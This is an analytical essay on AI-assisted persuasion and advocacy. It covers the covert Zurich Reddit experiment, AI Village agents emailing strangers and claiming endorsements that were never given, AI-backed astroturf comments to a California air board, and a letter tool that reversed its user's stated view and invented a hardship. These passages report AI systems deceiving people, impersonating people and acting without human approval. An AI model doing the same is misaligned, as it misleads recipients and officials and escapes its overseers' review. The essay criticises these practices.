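The software developer Simon Willison reconstructed these events from the project's logs in *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop “act of kindness”* (2025) and criticized Sage for letting the agents write to strangers at all. Adam Binksmith, who co-created the AI Village, replied that his team had not worked out how to handle the agents' emails because they had emailed few people until recently. He said Sage had now told them to stop sending unsolicited email, and conceded that it should probably have done so earlier,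 when they began writing to charities. He added that the reaction had been more negative than the team would have predicted. The Zurich team gave up its paper, but the AI Village continued, and AI Digest's *Interactive AI explainers* lists AI Village posts from July 2026.

It is hard to tell how much of Pike's anger was about being emailed. He also attacked the AI industry for its environmental damage, its spending and its effect on society, so any message from a chatbot might have angered him. Three complaints from famous programmers are also weak evidence of how the recipients who said nothing felt. Still, Sage had expected the emails to be a harmless gesture, and a few complaints like these were enough to make them news.

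### Deception

The Reddit accounts deceived people about who was speaking and what the speaker had lived through. A label would have dealt with the first problem but not always the second, which matters for the letter-writing tools that restraint groups might offer their supporters. A model helping a real voter write to Congress might add that the voter lost a job to automation. If the voter signs without noticing, the letter contains false testimony even if it discloses that AI helped write it. Jaidka and Ahmed make the related argument that disclosure rules alone are not enough, because AI can imitate the kinds of authority that make people believe a speaker.

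The Zurich team knew that its accounts were posing as people. At the AI Village, nobody asked for the false endorsements, but a charity that was emailed one would have been just as misinformed. A restraint group that told an agent to win support from other organizations could unknowingly announce the backing of a church or union that had refused. It would then have to apologize to that organization and to the people it had misled.

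The thank-you notes disclosed that AI had written them, but some people still misunderstood who was responsible. Willison saw comments from people outraged that Anthropic, the developer of Claude, would send such emails, although Anthropic had nothing to do with the project. The notes named the AI Village, but the model's name evidently stood out more. A restraint group that signed messages with a commercial model's name could cause the same confusion and might seem to speak for a company it wants regulated.

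Deception can hardly explain Pike's reaction, since he knew at once that an AI had written to him. Language Log's *From Mark V. Shaney to AI Village, and beyond* (2026) reports that in the 1980s Pike helped create a program that posted on an internet singles group under a human-sounding name and fooled many readers. That prank was more deceptive than the Christmas email. Whatever angered Pike in 2025 must have been something that labeling the sender as an AI does not fix. How labels affect persuasion and trust more generally is a separate question, which experiments have tested.

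### Consent

Users of r/changemyview had not agreed to become research subjects or to have a model guess their ethnicity. The consent problem is less obvious because they had agreed to hear opposing arguments, but from other people, on a forum whose rules banned bots.

In a Horizons interview, *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), the bioethicist Samia Hurst explained when researchers may skip consent. The risk must be no greater than that of daily life, there must be no other way to answer the question, and the knowledge must be worth it. The researchers must also tell participants as soon as possible and let them withdraw their data. Hurst thought that posing as a trauma therapist probably meant the Reddit study was no longer low-risk. She would also have required the moderators' permission, just as a researcher studying pupils has to ask the school.

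The researchers mainly defended themselves by arguing that asking for consent would have spoiled the study, because people behave differently when they know someone is trying to persuade them. They said paid volunteers in an artificial setting could not show how a real forum would respond to a hostile operator. This is a serious argument, and Angeliki Kerasidou, a bioethicist at Oxford, told Ho that high social value can sometimes justify deception in research. She also stressed informed consent and said researchers should engage with the communities they study.

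The moderators answered, in a passage Willison quotes, that other researchers had already studied the risk of AI manipulation extensively without experimenting on unwilling people. They also pointed out that OpenAI had tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) describes a study whose participants gave informed consent and learned afterwards whether their persuader had been human or AI. So the claim that AI can out-argue people did not depend on the Reddit experiment. The experiment added useful evidence that AI could do so unnoticed in a real community.

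Although the experiment needed unsuspecting users, the team could still have asked the moderators, who could have kept it secret. The moderators say they would have refused. A Retraction Watch reader commented that expecting a refusal is never an acceptable reason for not asking, which seems right. Going ahead without asking is worse than an oversight when the likely answer is no.

Political campaigns do not normally need people's consent to contact them. Canvassers may knock on doors and charities may send leaflets, so a restraint group does nothing wrong merely by starting a conversation. The objections to the Zurich experiment apply when the group enters a community whose members have banned AI, or infers private facts about people from their posts. They also apply if the group tests different messages on people to see which changes the most minds, because it is then running its own experiment.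 It could not easily use the researchers' defense, because a successful advert mainly benefits the campaign, whereas knowledge about manipulation benefits everyone.

If a restraint group repeated the Zurich experiment as a stunt to show how dangerous AI persuasion is, people might remember the group as an example of that danger. The Zurich researchers presented their results as a warning and urged platforms to improve their defenses. The Decoder remarked that if they had wanted to make the public aware of AI manipulation, they had probably succeeded. But much of the coverage was about their own misconduct, and they withdrew the evidence they had collected.

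The forum moderator Logan MacGregor felt violated by the experiment, but told Ho that the team was right about the challenges of AI and had probably meant well. His response suggests that people can accept an argument even when they resent how it was made. But this is only one person's view, and a volunteer who wants to keep AI out of a human space is likely to sympathize with warnings about AI.

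Damage to the forum itself may be harder to repair. Sara Gilbert, who directs research at Cornell's Citizens and Technology Lab, asked whether people would trust that they weren't talking to bots, and whether the community could serve its purpose if they didn't. This matters to restraint groups because small groups without much money need places where strangers will give an unfamiliar argument a fair hearing, and covert accounts make those places less useful to honest campaigners who come later.

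### Strangers' attention

Willison complained that the AI Village wasted the time of people who had nothing to do with the experiment. His complaint would be fair even if every email had been accurate and clearly labeled. Binksmith answered that the time lost was probably minimal. The Zurich researchers had made a similar defense, comparing their few comments a day with the forum's 7,000.

Binksmith is surely right about each individual recipient. Pike could see from the sender's name that a machine had written to him, and could have deleted the message in seconds. But the argument gets weaker as the number of recipients grows. A campaign might spend an afternoon emailing 100,000 people. If each of them spends 30 seconds on the message, together they lose about 830 hours, or roughly five months of one person's full-time work.

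Bulk email has burdened people like this for decades, and they mostly put up with it. But a newsletter is easy to recognize and skip, while AI can write each recipient a message that looks individual and takes longer to dismiss. The effort of writing also used to protect people. Someone who spends ten minutes on a letter to a stranger will not write thousands, and will think about who might want one. When writing takes almost no effort, the sender has no such reason to be selective. Advocates for every cause can reason that their own message takes only a few seconds, but the recipient has to deal with all of them.

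People also value some messages for the effort someone put into them. Willison thought that a thank-you note from an AI could not feel meaningful, and Da Rui and Fournes make a similar point about letters to representatives. Pike received six paragraphs of praise that no admirer had written. A restraint group that used AI to thank its donors or console a worried supporter could easily offend them, even if it disclosed that it was using AI.

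Whether a campaign can reasonably send someone an unsolicited message depends on who they are. A congressional office exists partly to hear from constituents, so a letter that a real constituent chose to send has a strong claim to be read, even if software helped word it. Journalists and charities expect some unsolicited messages, though mostly relevant ones. A programmer whose address an agent found in old code hasn't invited any contact. Samin's chatbot largely avoids the problem because people choose to use it. After the complaints, the AI Village agents also moved toward this approach and began building a prototype of a service for people who opted in.

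### Human review

In their draft on the Reddit experiment, the researchers wrote that a team member had reviewed every comment to make sure it was not harmful or unethical. Their earlier plan, as Munger points out in *do not worry about ethical implications*, allowed the review to happen "before or shortly after" a comment appeared, so a user might read a harmful reply before anyone on the team did. The reviewers let through comments in which the AI posed as a rape survivor and as a trauma counselor, so they evidently did not think the impersonation disqualifying.

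Nobody at Sage approved the AI Village emails before they went out. Anyone who had compared the messages about Heifer International with the charity's replies would have caught the false claims immediately. Willison objected mainly that software had decided to contact a stranger, a decision he thinks only a person should make. He was less concerned about the mistakes, since AI agents are well known to make them. In his view, even an accurate email would have been wrong if no person had judged it worth the recipient's time.

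Binksmith's defense was that the project tests how well agents handle real tasks, such as running a shop or organizing an event, and that they need email accounts for this. Keeping them away from the outside world would make the research less informative. But this only explains why the agents should be able to write to people. A staff member could have approved each message, and the team would still have seen what the agents wanted to send. A restraint group has even less excuse for sending unreviewed messages, since its outreach is not a test of what agents do when left alone.

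Reviewing every message would cancel much of the benefit of using AI. At one minute each, 10,000 messages would take a person about 170 hours, or a month of full-time work. That is much faster than writing them by hand, but it limits a campaign whose whole appeal was that it didn't need staff. A group could reasonably check only a sample of the replies from a chatbot that people choose to use, though the invented survey figure from Samin's bot shows that errors would get through. Recipients of unsolicited messages haven't accepted that risk, so checking only a sample of those messages is harder to defend.

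Instructing the software is a weaker safeguard than having a person approve its messages. Sage changed its agents' prompt but left their email accounts open. Willison at first considered this a poor solution, then realized that some instruction was necessary anyway, because agents with free use of a computer could register for another email service. A campaign doesn't need to give its software that much freedom. It can use a model only to draft messages, and have its staff choose the recipients and do the sending.

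The choice of recipients deserves as much care as the wording. Hawking describes Pike as a thoughtful skeptic of AI hype, and in his outburst Pike accused the industry of "blowing up society", so a restraint group looking for prominent supporters might well have put him on its list. If the group had had an agent contact him, it would have sent an AI-written appeal to a man who hated AI-written email, and it would have looked hypocritical. A staff member who had read a few of his posts would have known to write to him personally.

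## The AI-assisted comments against Southern California's clean-air rules

In Southern California in 2025, a public board received more than 20,000 emails against two proposed clean-air rules and then rejected them. The board had a decision to make, unlike the private individuals the Zurich researchers and the AI Village wrote to. A consultant with ties to the gas industry organized the emails to oppose regulation, but groups that campaign for AI restraint also depend on letters from constituents, and software companies sell nonprofits the same kind of AI tools.

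### The rules, the emails and the vote

The South Coast Air Quality Management District regulates air pollution for more than 17 million people in and around Los Angeles. Gas furnaces and water heaters emit nitrogen oxides, which form smog, and the district spent nearly two years on rules to shift sales toward electric models. According to Takemura's *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?*, the rules would have set manufacturers targets of 30 percent electric heat pumps by 2027 and 90 percent by 2036. Manufacturers would also have paid $50 to $500 for each gas appliance they sold. Residents could still have bought gas heaters, probably at a higher price. The district expected the rules to prevent about 2,500 premature deaths.

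Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, ran a campaign against the rules. He is also a partner at California Strategies, a lobbying firm whose clients include the parent company of Southern California Gas. Klink hired CiviClick, a Washington company that called itself an "AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform". In *How a David vs. Goliath Policy Fight in California Scored an Unexpected Victory*, a sponsored interview in Campaigns & Elections, he recalled that CiviClick had guaranteed its results. Its chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, said in the same interview that the company had approached more than half a million people from its own database. The district amended the rules partway through, so the campaign needed a second round, which Klink said produced three times as many emails as the first. If the total of 20,000 covers both rounds, the first produced about 5,000 emails and the second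 about 15,000.

The district normally receives only a handful of comments on an agenda item. On 6 June 2025, its board rejected the rules 7 to 5 and sent them back to a committee. As of March 2026, it had not set a date to reconsider them.

The source of the emails became widely known in February 2026, when the *Los Angeles Times* published an investigation based on public records. Government Technology reprinted it as *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*. The article reported, citing agency insiders, that the emails had almost certainly influenced the board. Klink replied that they were part of a larger effort in which almost 40 local governments and almost 100 business and community groups had opposed the rules. He said the district had explained the costs poorly, and that CiviClick had made it easy for residents to voice their concerns. He did not answer questions about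 who had paid.

The emails may not have decided the vote. A federal prosecutor had threatened to sue over any penalties on gas appliances, and a federal appeals court had struck down Berkeley's ban on gas in new buildings. Some of the roughly 250 people who joined the board's meeting objected to the cost. The boldest claims about the emails' influence come from Klink and Clevinger, who were advertising their services. Still, one changed vote would have produced a tie and two would have passed the rules, so the emails could have been decisive.

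### How many of the emails were false

The district's staff grew suspicious and, according to Takemura, wrote to 172 of the people named as senders. Five replied. Two confirmed that they had sent a message, and three knew nothing about it.

Three out of five is 60 percent, but five replies are very weak evidence about 20,000 emails. A 95 percent confidence interval shows which false shares are reasonably compatible with such a result. Its lower end is the share *p* at which three or more denials in five replies would occur only 2.5 percent of the time:

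10*p*³(1 − *p*)² + 5*p*⁴(1 − *p*) + *p*⁵ = 0.025.

This puts the lower end of *p* at about 15 percent. The matching calculation for three or fewer denials puts the upper end at about 95 percent. The 20,000 emails could therefore represent anywhere from about 1,000 to about 17,000 willing people. These figures assume one email per person, but some people may have written in both rounds.

The interval also assumes that the five people who replied were typical, which is doubtful. People who discover a forged letter may have more reason to answer than people who sent a real one. But people whose details came from an old list may never have seen the district's message. Among the 172 people contacted, the false share could be as low as 2 percent, if all those who didn't reply had sent their emails, or as high as 99 percent, if none of them had. Staff may also have chosen emails that already looked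 suspicious. Some of the denials could be mistaken too, because a person who tapped a link in an advert might not remember it as writing to an air-quality agency.

The district would need about 380 replies to estimate the share of false comments to within five percentage points. At the response rate it got, it would have to write to about 13,000 people. Its spokesperson said the replies it received did not allow a definitive conclusion about the whole batch.

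One email thanked Wayne Nastri, the head of the agency, for opposing a rule that his own agency had written. This suggests that nobody who understood the rules read the email before it went out, though a real person might still have agreed to send it. Several messages that appeared to come from different people had the same CiviClick address, but this may mean little, since a platform can relay many people's letters through one account.

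It is uncertain whether AI wrote any of these emails. Clevinger told both the *Los Angeles Times* and Takemura that CiviClick had not used AI in this campaign, although he confirmed that it sells AI tools for personalizing messages. In the sponsored interview he had boasted of "personalized 1-to-1 messages" in place of standard form letters, but software can produce these without AI by rotating prewritten paragraphs. Dylan Plummer of the Sierra Club, an environmental group that supported the rules, said he was highly skeptical of the denial. Whether AI was involved makes no difference to the three people who said they had never written, but it greatly affects which laws apply.

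### Similar complaints and the calls for prosecution

In the San Francisco Bay Area, a group called the Common Sense Coalition used a different platform, Speak4, to email another air district's board about pollution rules. The *San Francisco Chronicle* found at least ten emails sent in the names of people who had not agreed to them, according to a Sierra Club press release that CleanTechnica published as *California Lawmakers Urge Attorney General to Investigate AI Astroturf Campaign*. One of those people, Anthony Clewis, said the letter in his name "was forged."

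In North Carolina, two county commissioners replied to emails that CiviClick had helped produce in support of a gas pipeline. They learned that the constituents had not sent the emails and knew nothing about them. The commissioners could discover this only because the emails carried real people's contact details. A campaign could instead invent constituents, create email accounts for them, and have a model answer any replies.

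Neither case shows how common the problem was. Ten forged letters would be a scandal in a batch of twenty but might be a vendor's error in a batch of several thousand, although ten people's names would have been misused either way.

In February 2026, environmental and health groups asked California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, and the Los Angeles district attorney to investigate the Southern California emails. They also publicized a tool that let residents search for comments sent in their name, according to CleanTechnica's *Advocates Call on California Attorney General, LA District Attorney to Investigate AI*. In March, 22 state and local officials backed the request in a letter that extended it to the Bay Area and to three more district attorneys. Takemura reported that month that no formal investigation had begun, and none appears to have been announced since. The air district was considering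 checking the emails more aggressively and setting up a secure portal for future comments.

The campaign has therefore lost very little so far. Its emails became a scandal eight months after the vote, and the vote still stands. This should not much encourage a restraint group, because the gas campaign only had to stop a rule once, while a law restraining AI would have to stay in force after the tactics behind it were exposed.

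### How a platform turns a contact list into letters

Advocacy platforms exist because officials ignore form letters. CiviClick's *Grassroots Advocacy Software 101* warns that staff easily discount thousands of identical messages. Its competitor Quorum makes the same pitch in *AI-Powered Personalization Is the New Standard in Grassroots Advocacy* (2025).

The process starts with a list of names, addresses and tags that record each person's interests. The client supplies a default message, and the platform contacts people whose tags suggest they will agree. Anyone who responds gives brief details, which the software turns into a letter and sends to the right official, using the writer's address. In CiviClick's *An AI-Powered Content Boom Is Coming to Advocacy*, Clevinger said the AI could make the text more conservative, more progressive, happier or angrier, and could imitate a regional dialect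 such as South Boston's.

Suppose a restraint group used such a platform to support the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require companies to be able to shut down their models. Its list might include a nurse in Fresno, tagged "child safety" because she once signed a petition about chatbots for teenagers, and a retired electrician in Bakersfield, tagged "jobs". Both receive a text with a link. The nurse types, "My son is on his chatbot all night." The software writes that, as a mother in Fresno, she has watched her son lose sleep to a machine nobody can switch off, and that she wants her representative to vote for the bill. The electrician taps the link but types nothing, so the software writes him a paragraph saying he has seen skilled trades disappear. The two letters share no sentences, and a congressional office would have no obvious reason to connect them.

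The nurse and the electrician might be happy with these letters or appalled by them. The nurse agreed to be contacted about teenagers' chatbots, not to lobby for control over the most powerful models. If the platform counts her click as permission to write in her name, she may never see the finished text. If it shows her the text with her details filled in and the send button ready, she may approve it as carelessly as people accept a website's terms of service. The electrician is in a worse position, because the software made up an opinion and a working life that he never described.

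If Congress amended the bill and the group ran a second round, as Klink's campaign did, her approval of the first letter would not cover a new one about different provisions. The group would need to ask her again, but if it were in a hurry, it might reuse her details because she had already agreed once.

Clients can pay for a guaranteed response, which adds to the risk. On its home page, CiviClick offers to guarantee how many people will act if it can assemble an audience 40 to 50 times as large, which implies a response rate of 2 to 2.5 percent. The Southern California campaign got 20,000 emails from an audience of half a million over two rounds, or about 2 percent a round. Real clicks could have produced the whole total, and nothing public shows that CiviClick padded it. But a vendor that is falling short of a promised number has a reason to accept doubtful signs of consent, and the client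 may prefer not to ask about them.

### The merger letter that reversed its sender's view

In August 2026, one of these tools reversed a writer's opinion. The group Neighbors for Strong Communities was texting Californians to warn that the film studio Paramount might leave the state. It offered to help them write to Attorney General Bonta, whom the clean-air groups had also approached, about his lawsuit to block Paramount's takeover of Warner Bros. Discovery.

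Rachel Antell, an archival film researcher who opposed the merger, tried the tool and described the result in *I Typed ‘Block the Merger.’ AI Revised it to ‘Drop Your Opposition.’* (2026). The site suggested that she describe losing a job or struggling to make ends meet. Instead she typed a sentence thanking Bonta for working to block the merger and save media jobs. The tool put a draft urging Bonta to "drop your opposition" in her email account, under her name and ZIP code. The draft also mentioned a time when she had found it impossible to get steady work, though she had not described one.

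Antell's experience is a single case, and she was testing a tool she already distrusted. Most people who followed the link probably agreed with the group, so the software would have had no opposing view to reverse. The site also let Antell read the draft and left it to her to send. Tanner Kelly, who co-founded both the group and the company that made the tool, calls the letters "AI-assisted" and says the software helps people tell their real stories. He declined to say who was paying for the campaign.

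Her test is still revealing because the tool's conclusion evidently did not depend on what she wrote. A supporter of the merger would have agreed with the letter's conclusion and never noticed that it was fixed in advance. Such a supporter might also sign the letter without noticing the invented hardship. Officials who read a few hundred of these letters could believe that hundreds of constituents had been unemployed for long periods.

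A restraint group could make the same mistake without meaning to. If it told a model to turn each supporter's comment into a letter supporting a ban on superintelligence, a supporter who wrote "I use AI every day and only want better safety testing" might get a letter demanding the ban. The group could prevent this by having the software stop whenever a comment conflicts with the campaign's request. The group would then collect fewer letters and learn that some supporters want something milder.

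### The net neutrality comments of 2017

Campaigners could fake millions of public comments before modern language models existed. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission proposed to repeal its net neutrality rules, which required internet providers to treat all traffic equally. It received 22 million comments, and New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake.

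The Assembly Committee on Elections' *AB 1736* (2026), an analysis written for California legislators, breaks down the figures. Contractors hired by the broadband industry, which wanted the repeal, submitted more than 8.5 million comments using people's identities without their knowledge. A 19-year-old college student who supported net neutrality used software to invent names and addresses for more than 7.7 million other comments. An unknown party submitted another 1.6 million under fictitious identities.

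The industry's share of the fraud shows the risk of buying letters from a vendor. The investigation found no direct evidence that the broadband companies knew what their contractors were doing, but it did find that the campaign's organizers had largely ignored clear warning signs. The student's case shows that restraint groups also face a risk from individual supporters. He favored regulation and produced nearly as many fakes as the whole industry, without needing approval from any organization that could have stopped him.

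At most about four million of the comments were genuine, less than a fifth of the total. Fake comments on both sides outnumbered those from people who had taken the time to explain how the repeal would affect them, and officials would have learned almost nothing about public opinion from the totals.

AI was therefore not needed to produce so many comments. The committee's analysis quotes the bill's author as saying that the FCC received over 22 million comments from bots, which is wrong, and elsewhere cites researchers who traced only a little over one million to language-generating software. In 2017, investigators could look for repeated phrases and suspicious batches of names. A language model can give every letter its own wording, so the best remaining check is to ask the supposed senders. That may produce little, since the air district received only five replies.

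### Whether officials can tell

Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner, political scientists at Cornell University, tested whether legislators treat AI-written emails differently. In a 2020 field experiment, they sent about 32,000 emails on six policy issues to more than 7,000 state legislators. The language model GPT-3 wrote some of the emails and people wrote the others. *The potential impact of emerging technologies on democratic representation*, their 2023 paper on the experiment, reports that the response rate was less than two percentage points lower for the AI-written emails.

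A reply shows that an office took a letter seriously enough to answer, not that the letter changed anyone's vote, and an office might answer every letter that appears to come from a voter. But GPT-3 was much weaker than the models campaigners can use now, and it wrote well enough to get nearly the same treatment as a human. Officials are unlikely to recognize AI-written letters by their style.

The experiment also leaves out the effect of volume. A legislator has no reason to suspect a few plausible emails on different subjects, but an air-quality board that usually gets a handful of comments has reason to be suspicious when it suddenly receives 20,000. Restraint groups would face the same difference. A city council considering a data center might be as unused to mass email as the air district was, while a member of Congress gets so much mail that another few thousand letters might not stand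 out.

### California's new laws

The Southern California emails helped produce new legislation. State senator Christopher Cabaldon cited them in support of SB 1159, which the legislature passed with no votes against it. The governor signed it on 30 September 2026.

The law clarifies that an AI system is not a "person" or "member of the public" under several statutes that let people comment on government decisions or request records. It also forbids knowingly using AI to create the false impression that a human has contacted a government agency. The enacted text, in GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026), still lets people use AI to take part themselves, as long as they do so about as often and as much as an ordinary person would.

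If Clevinger's denial is true, this ban would not have covered the emails that inspired it. A company that forged letters with a mail-merge program would not have used AI, so prosecutors would need another law, such as one against identity fraud. Someone accused under the new ban could also argue that they had trusted a vendor and did not know the letters were false. The ban probably would not cover Antell's draft either. If she had sent it unread, a real person would have contacted Bonta, even though the letter misrepresented her views.

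A second new law, AB 1736, applies whether or not a campaign uses AI. California already barred lobbyists and lobbying firms from creating a false appearance of public support and from writing to state officials in someone's name without consent. The new law extends both bans to organizations that employ lobbyists. But the Assembly Committee on Elections notes that these rules cover lobbying of the state but not of local agencies, so they might not apply to a campaign aimed at a regional air district. The committee also found only one past enforcement case, in which a lobbyist and a firm paid $2,000 after sending the legislature a message from a coalition that did not exist.

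A restraint group that helped 20,000 Californians each write one letter would apparently comply with SB 1159, because its volume limit applies to each person's own activity. It is less clear whether a supporter could authorize an AI agent to comment, week after week, on every proposed rule about data centers in the state. The supporter's opinion might be sincere, but no ordinary person comments that often.

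Oakland Privacy and the First Amendment Coalition opposed the bill, arguing that it hindered public participation without doing much about fraud, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1159* (2026). The committee proposed amendments to protect people who use AI for their own comments, and the final law contains such a protection. The critics were right that proving who sent a letter is the difficult part. Agencies may now use software to detect AI, but it cannot show whether the person named on a letter agreed to the text.

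### Form letters and help with writing

Defenders of these tools can reasonably reply that none of this is new. Campaign groups have handed out form letters for generations, and a voter who signs one may never have thought about the issue. AI tools can improve on form letters by prompting people for their own reasons. They also help people who find it hard to take part, including people with disabilities, as the committee on privacy accepted. One British service, Objector, writes objections to building plans for residents. Its founders created it after spending, by their estimate, hundreds of hours trying to understand the planning system.

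There is a strong argument for AI as a writing aid. If only people with free time and a good education can write an effective letter, officials already hear a distorted version of public opinion, and AI could correct some of that distortion. A restraint group would have good reason to help a night-shift worker explain why automation frightens her.

But this defense does not justify hiding a campaign's role in the letters. An office can count recognizable form letters as signatures on a petition, but not if software has reworded each one. The night-shift worker doesn't need that role hidden, because her letter would be just as clear if it ended with a line saying she wrote it with a campaign's tool. That line would hurt only a campaign that wants its supporters to appear to have written independently.

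### What officials lose when letters take no effort

Cabaldon said in Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI* that public comment depends on some "friction", because the effort of commenting shows that a person cares. He asked how a mayor or senator can know what matters to the public if AI reduces that effort to zero.

Suppose that in one district 1,000 people care enough about an AI bill to spend twenty minutes writing a letter, and another 30,000 would mildly agree with it if asked. At most 1,000 people will write, so the number of letters is a rough guide to how many voters feel strongly. If sending a letter takes only one tap, the number depends mainly on how many of the 31,000 a campaign can afford to reach. A group with money for a hundred thousand text messages will seem to have more passionate supporters than a group with money for a thousand,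 even if the second group's supporters care far more. CiviClick's guarantee even lets a client decide in advance how many letters it wants.

Mild agreement is still worth knowing about, but an opinion poll measures it better than letters do. Once officials realize this, they will give less weight to every letter, including the ones that took effort. Plummer told *Planning Magazine* that the more AI comments people submit, the less credible all comments become. He expects agencies to respond with checks that discourage people from taking part. The air district is considering human verification for every submission. Asking for a ZIP code is a small burden, but asking for identity documents could deter a tenant who is afraid of her landlord or an employee who wants to criticize the AI company they work for.

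A movement that relies on real constituents loses most from this. The gas industry's allies also had lawyers, lobbyists, local governments and a sympathetic federal prosecutor, and would have kept them even if the board had thrown out every email. AI companies have similar resources, along with jobs and investment that a state may be afraid to lose. A restraint group often has little to offer a legislator except evidence that voters in the district are worried. Forgery by anyone also gives officials an excuse to dismiss honest opponents.

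Restraint groups would therefore harm themselves by helping to make letters worthless, even if each letter they sent came from a real supporter who had agreed to it. They could use AI in ways that still let a representative's office see the supporter's effort. A group might have a model explain the bill and correct a supporter's spelling, but require at least a paragraph in the supporter's own words. It could tell the office how it recruited the writers and how many people had declined, and ask each writer to take a call from the representative's staff. Two hundred constituents who will take a call are better evidence of support than 20,000 emails of which perhaps 1,000 are real, and a volunteer group can find that many people without buying a database.

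## PauseAI's ban on AI-generated images and the charge of hypocrisy

PauseAI wants governments to stop the training of the most powerful AI systems. As of March 2026, its *Communication Strategy* allowed members to use AI models for research and for working on ideas, but not to publish AI-generated images or videos. The group warned that members "can easily be labeled as hypocrites" if they "clearly use AI-generated content", even though PauseAI is not against AI as such.

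The word "clearly" suggests that PauseAI is concerned with what the public will notice, and its reasoning does not imply that an AI image wrongs anybody. People probably notice AI-generated images sooner than AI-generated text, which would explain why PauseAI bans the images but, according to its statement of values, has AI models translate its website. The same statement says that using AI "is ok" and that the group doesn't want "purity spirals" about being against AI.

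A rule based on what people notice gets weaker as image generators improve. A volunteer might see no point in following it if nobody could tell that a photograph was synthetic. PauseAI's other principles would still forbid some of these images. The group promises transparency by default and tells members not to spread unverified information, so a convincing picture of a protest that never happened would break its rules even if no one accused the group of hypocrisy.

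Other restraint groups have made different choices. Samin's organization runs a chatbot that argues for its cause and openly tells users it is a machine. The Future of Life Institute pays people to reach audiences. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in April that the institute had funded 30 projects making AI safety content since the previous year and planned to spend $100,000 a month. Some of the creators who work with the movement mostly post about other subjects. PauseAI itself offers an Email Builder, a web app that helps people write to a politician. PauseAI's description of it does not specify whether a model does the writing. If one does, the app would fall outside the ban on images but would still raise the problems with AI-written letters to officials.

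### Which demands AI use contradicts

Whether a group is hypocritical depends on what it demands of others. Someone who thinks nobody should use generative AI contradicts that view by using it even once, in private. Most restraint groups ask for much less than a total ban.

| Demand | Use of AI that would contradict it |
|---|---|
| Nobody should use generative AI | Any use, including private drafting |
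| Nobody should publish AI images or video | Publishing them, even with a label |
| AI content must carry a label | Publishing it without one |
| Developers need a license or an outside audit | None, because the duty falls on developers |
| Nobody should train larger models | None directly, though paying for a model helps to fund the next one |
| Nobody should build superintelligence | None with present models |

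The Future of Life Institute organized the first well-known call for a pause. Its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023) explained that the institute wanted developers to stop training models larger than GPT-4 for six months, and that this did not imply a ban on using systems already on the market. PauseAI likewise says almost all existing AI would remain legal under its proposal and that it does not consider current models an existential threat.

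Volunteers who use a leading 2026 model still rely on technology that PauseAI's GPT-4 limit would have prevented. This is awkward but need not be inconsistent. A resident who fought a new motorway can drive on it once it opens, since staying off it will not restore the fields it was built on.

Unlike drivers on a free road, who do not pay for the next one, AI subscribers help pay for the next model. Some people who want a pause therefore favor boycotting AI that replaces human workers, to weaken companies' incentive to build more of it. But the sums a campaign group spends are tiny. Fifty volunteers paying $20 a month would give a developer $12,000 a year, which could hardly change its plans. A group still bothered by this can use a free service or run an open model on its own computers. But if it urged the public to cancel their subscriptions, it would have to cancel its own, however small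 the sum.

### Why "you use it too" is a bad rebuttal that still works

Suppose a volunteer tells a town meeting that companies are training systems they cannot control, and that governments should stop them. Someone in the audience points out that a chatbot translated the volunteer's leaflet. This has no bearing on whether the companies can control their systems. Philosophers call this reply *tu quoque*, Latin for "you too", and usually class it as a fallacy because it addresses the speaker's conduct instead of the claim.

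Critics who call it hypocritical for a restraint group to use AI also overlook the difference between wanting a rule for everyone and following it alone. A councillor who campaigns for a lower speed limit can drive at the present one in the meantime, because slowing down does little for safety unless others do the same, and it may annoy the drivers behind. A restraint group that gave up AI by itself would work more slowly than its opponents and would not delay any dangerous model.

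Still, the heckler sometimes has a point. Most people cannot check claims about advanced AI for themselves, so they look for signs of sincerity, and a speaker's conduct is a reasonable one. PauseAI invites this judgment because its *Communication Strategy* advises members to show fear and anger, on the ground that people will accept the message only if the manner matches it. A speaker who sounds frightened beside a jokey AI-generated poster would fail that test. Conduct can also be evidence of how hard a demand would be to meet. If a group that wants everyone to abstain from AI cannot produce its own newsletter without it, listeners learn that abstaining is harder than the group admits.

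The charge of hypocrisy can hurt even when it is unfair, because it takes seconds to make and much longer to answer. The volunteer has to explain the difference between using a model and training one, and perhaps also why PauseAI's old limit was GPT-4, and by then the meeting is discussing the leaflet instead of AI restraint. PauseAI's rule spares its members this conversation, at least about images.

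### Experiments on hypocrisy

In *Why Do We Hate Hypocrites?*, Jordan and colleagues (2017) argued that people dislike hypocrites because condemning an act falsely signals that the condemner doesn't do it. In one online experiment, 619 participants read stories about misconduct such as cheating on a take-home exam or doping in a track team. They thought better of a character who condemned the misconduct, but only when they didn't know how that character behaved. In another experiment, condemning an act suggested good behavior more convincingly than directly claiming to behave well.

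Participants judged hypocrites more harshly than people who simply lied about their own conduct. But they were far more forgiving of "honest hypocrites", who condemned an act while admitting that they sometimes did it. Admitting to an unrelated fault did not earn the same forgiveness. So people seem to object mainly to the false impression hypocrites give, and can tolerate a good deal of inconsistency from someone who is frank about it.

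This fits PauseAI's situation fairly well. Someone who hears the name "PauseAI" may assume that its members avoid AI, and an AI-generated poster would then look like proof that they were pretending. PauseAI never promised to avoid AI, but the public could infer that it did. Its statement that "using AI is ok" is the kind of admission that helped the honest hypocrites. But Jordan's characters admitted their fault while condemning it, and few people who see a poster will have read the group's website. A short admission on the poster itself would be closer to what the participants saw.

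The experiments concerned fictional individuals who had broken ordinary moral rules, whereas a restraint group is an organization asking for a law, and people may hold organizations to a different standard. Many people may also see nothing immoral in using a chatbot, and so nothing to forgive. The results apply best to a group that condemns AI-generated content as such and then publishes some.

Climate campaigning is a closer comparison, because its advocates also depend on the technology they want to restrict. *Statements about climate researchers' carbon footprints affect their credibility and the impact of their advice* (Attari et al., 2016) reports two large online surveys. Participants read about a researcher who advised people to fly less, save energy at home and use public transport, and whose own carbon footprint varied between descriptions. A large footprint greatly reduced the researcher's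 credibility. It also weakened participants' stated intentions to change their own energy use, including those of participants who thought climate change was important.

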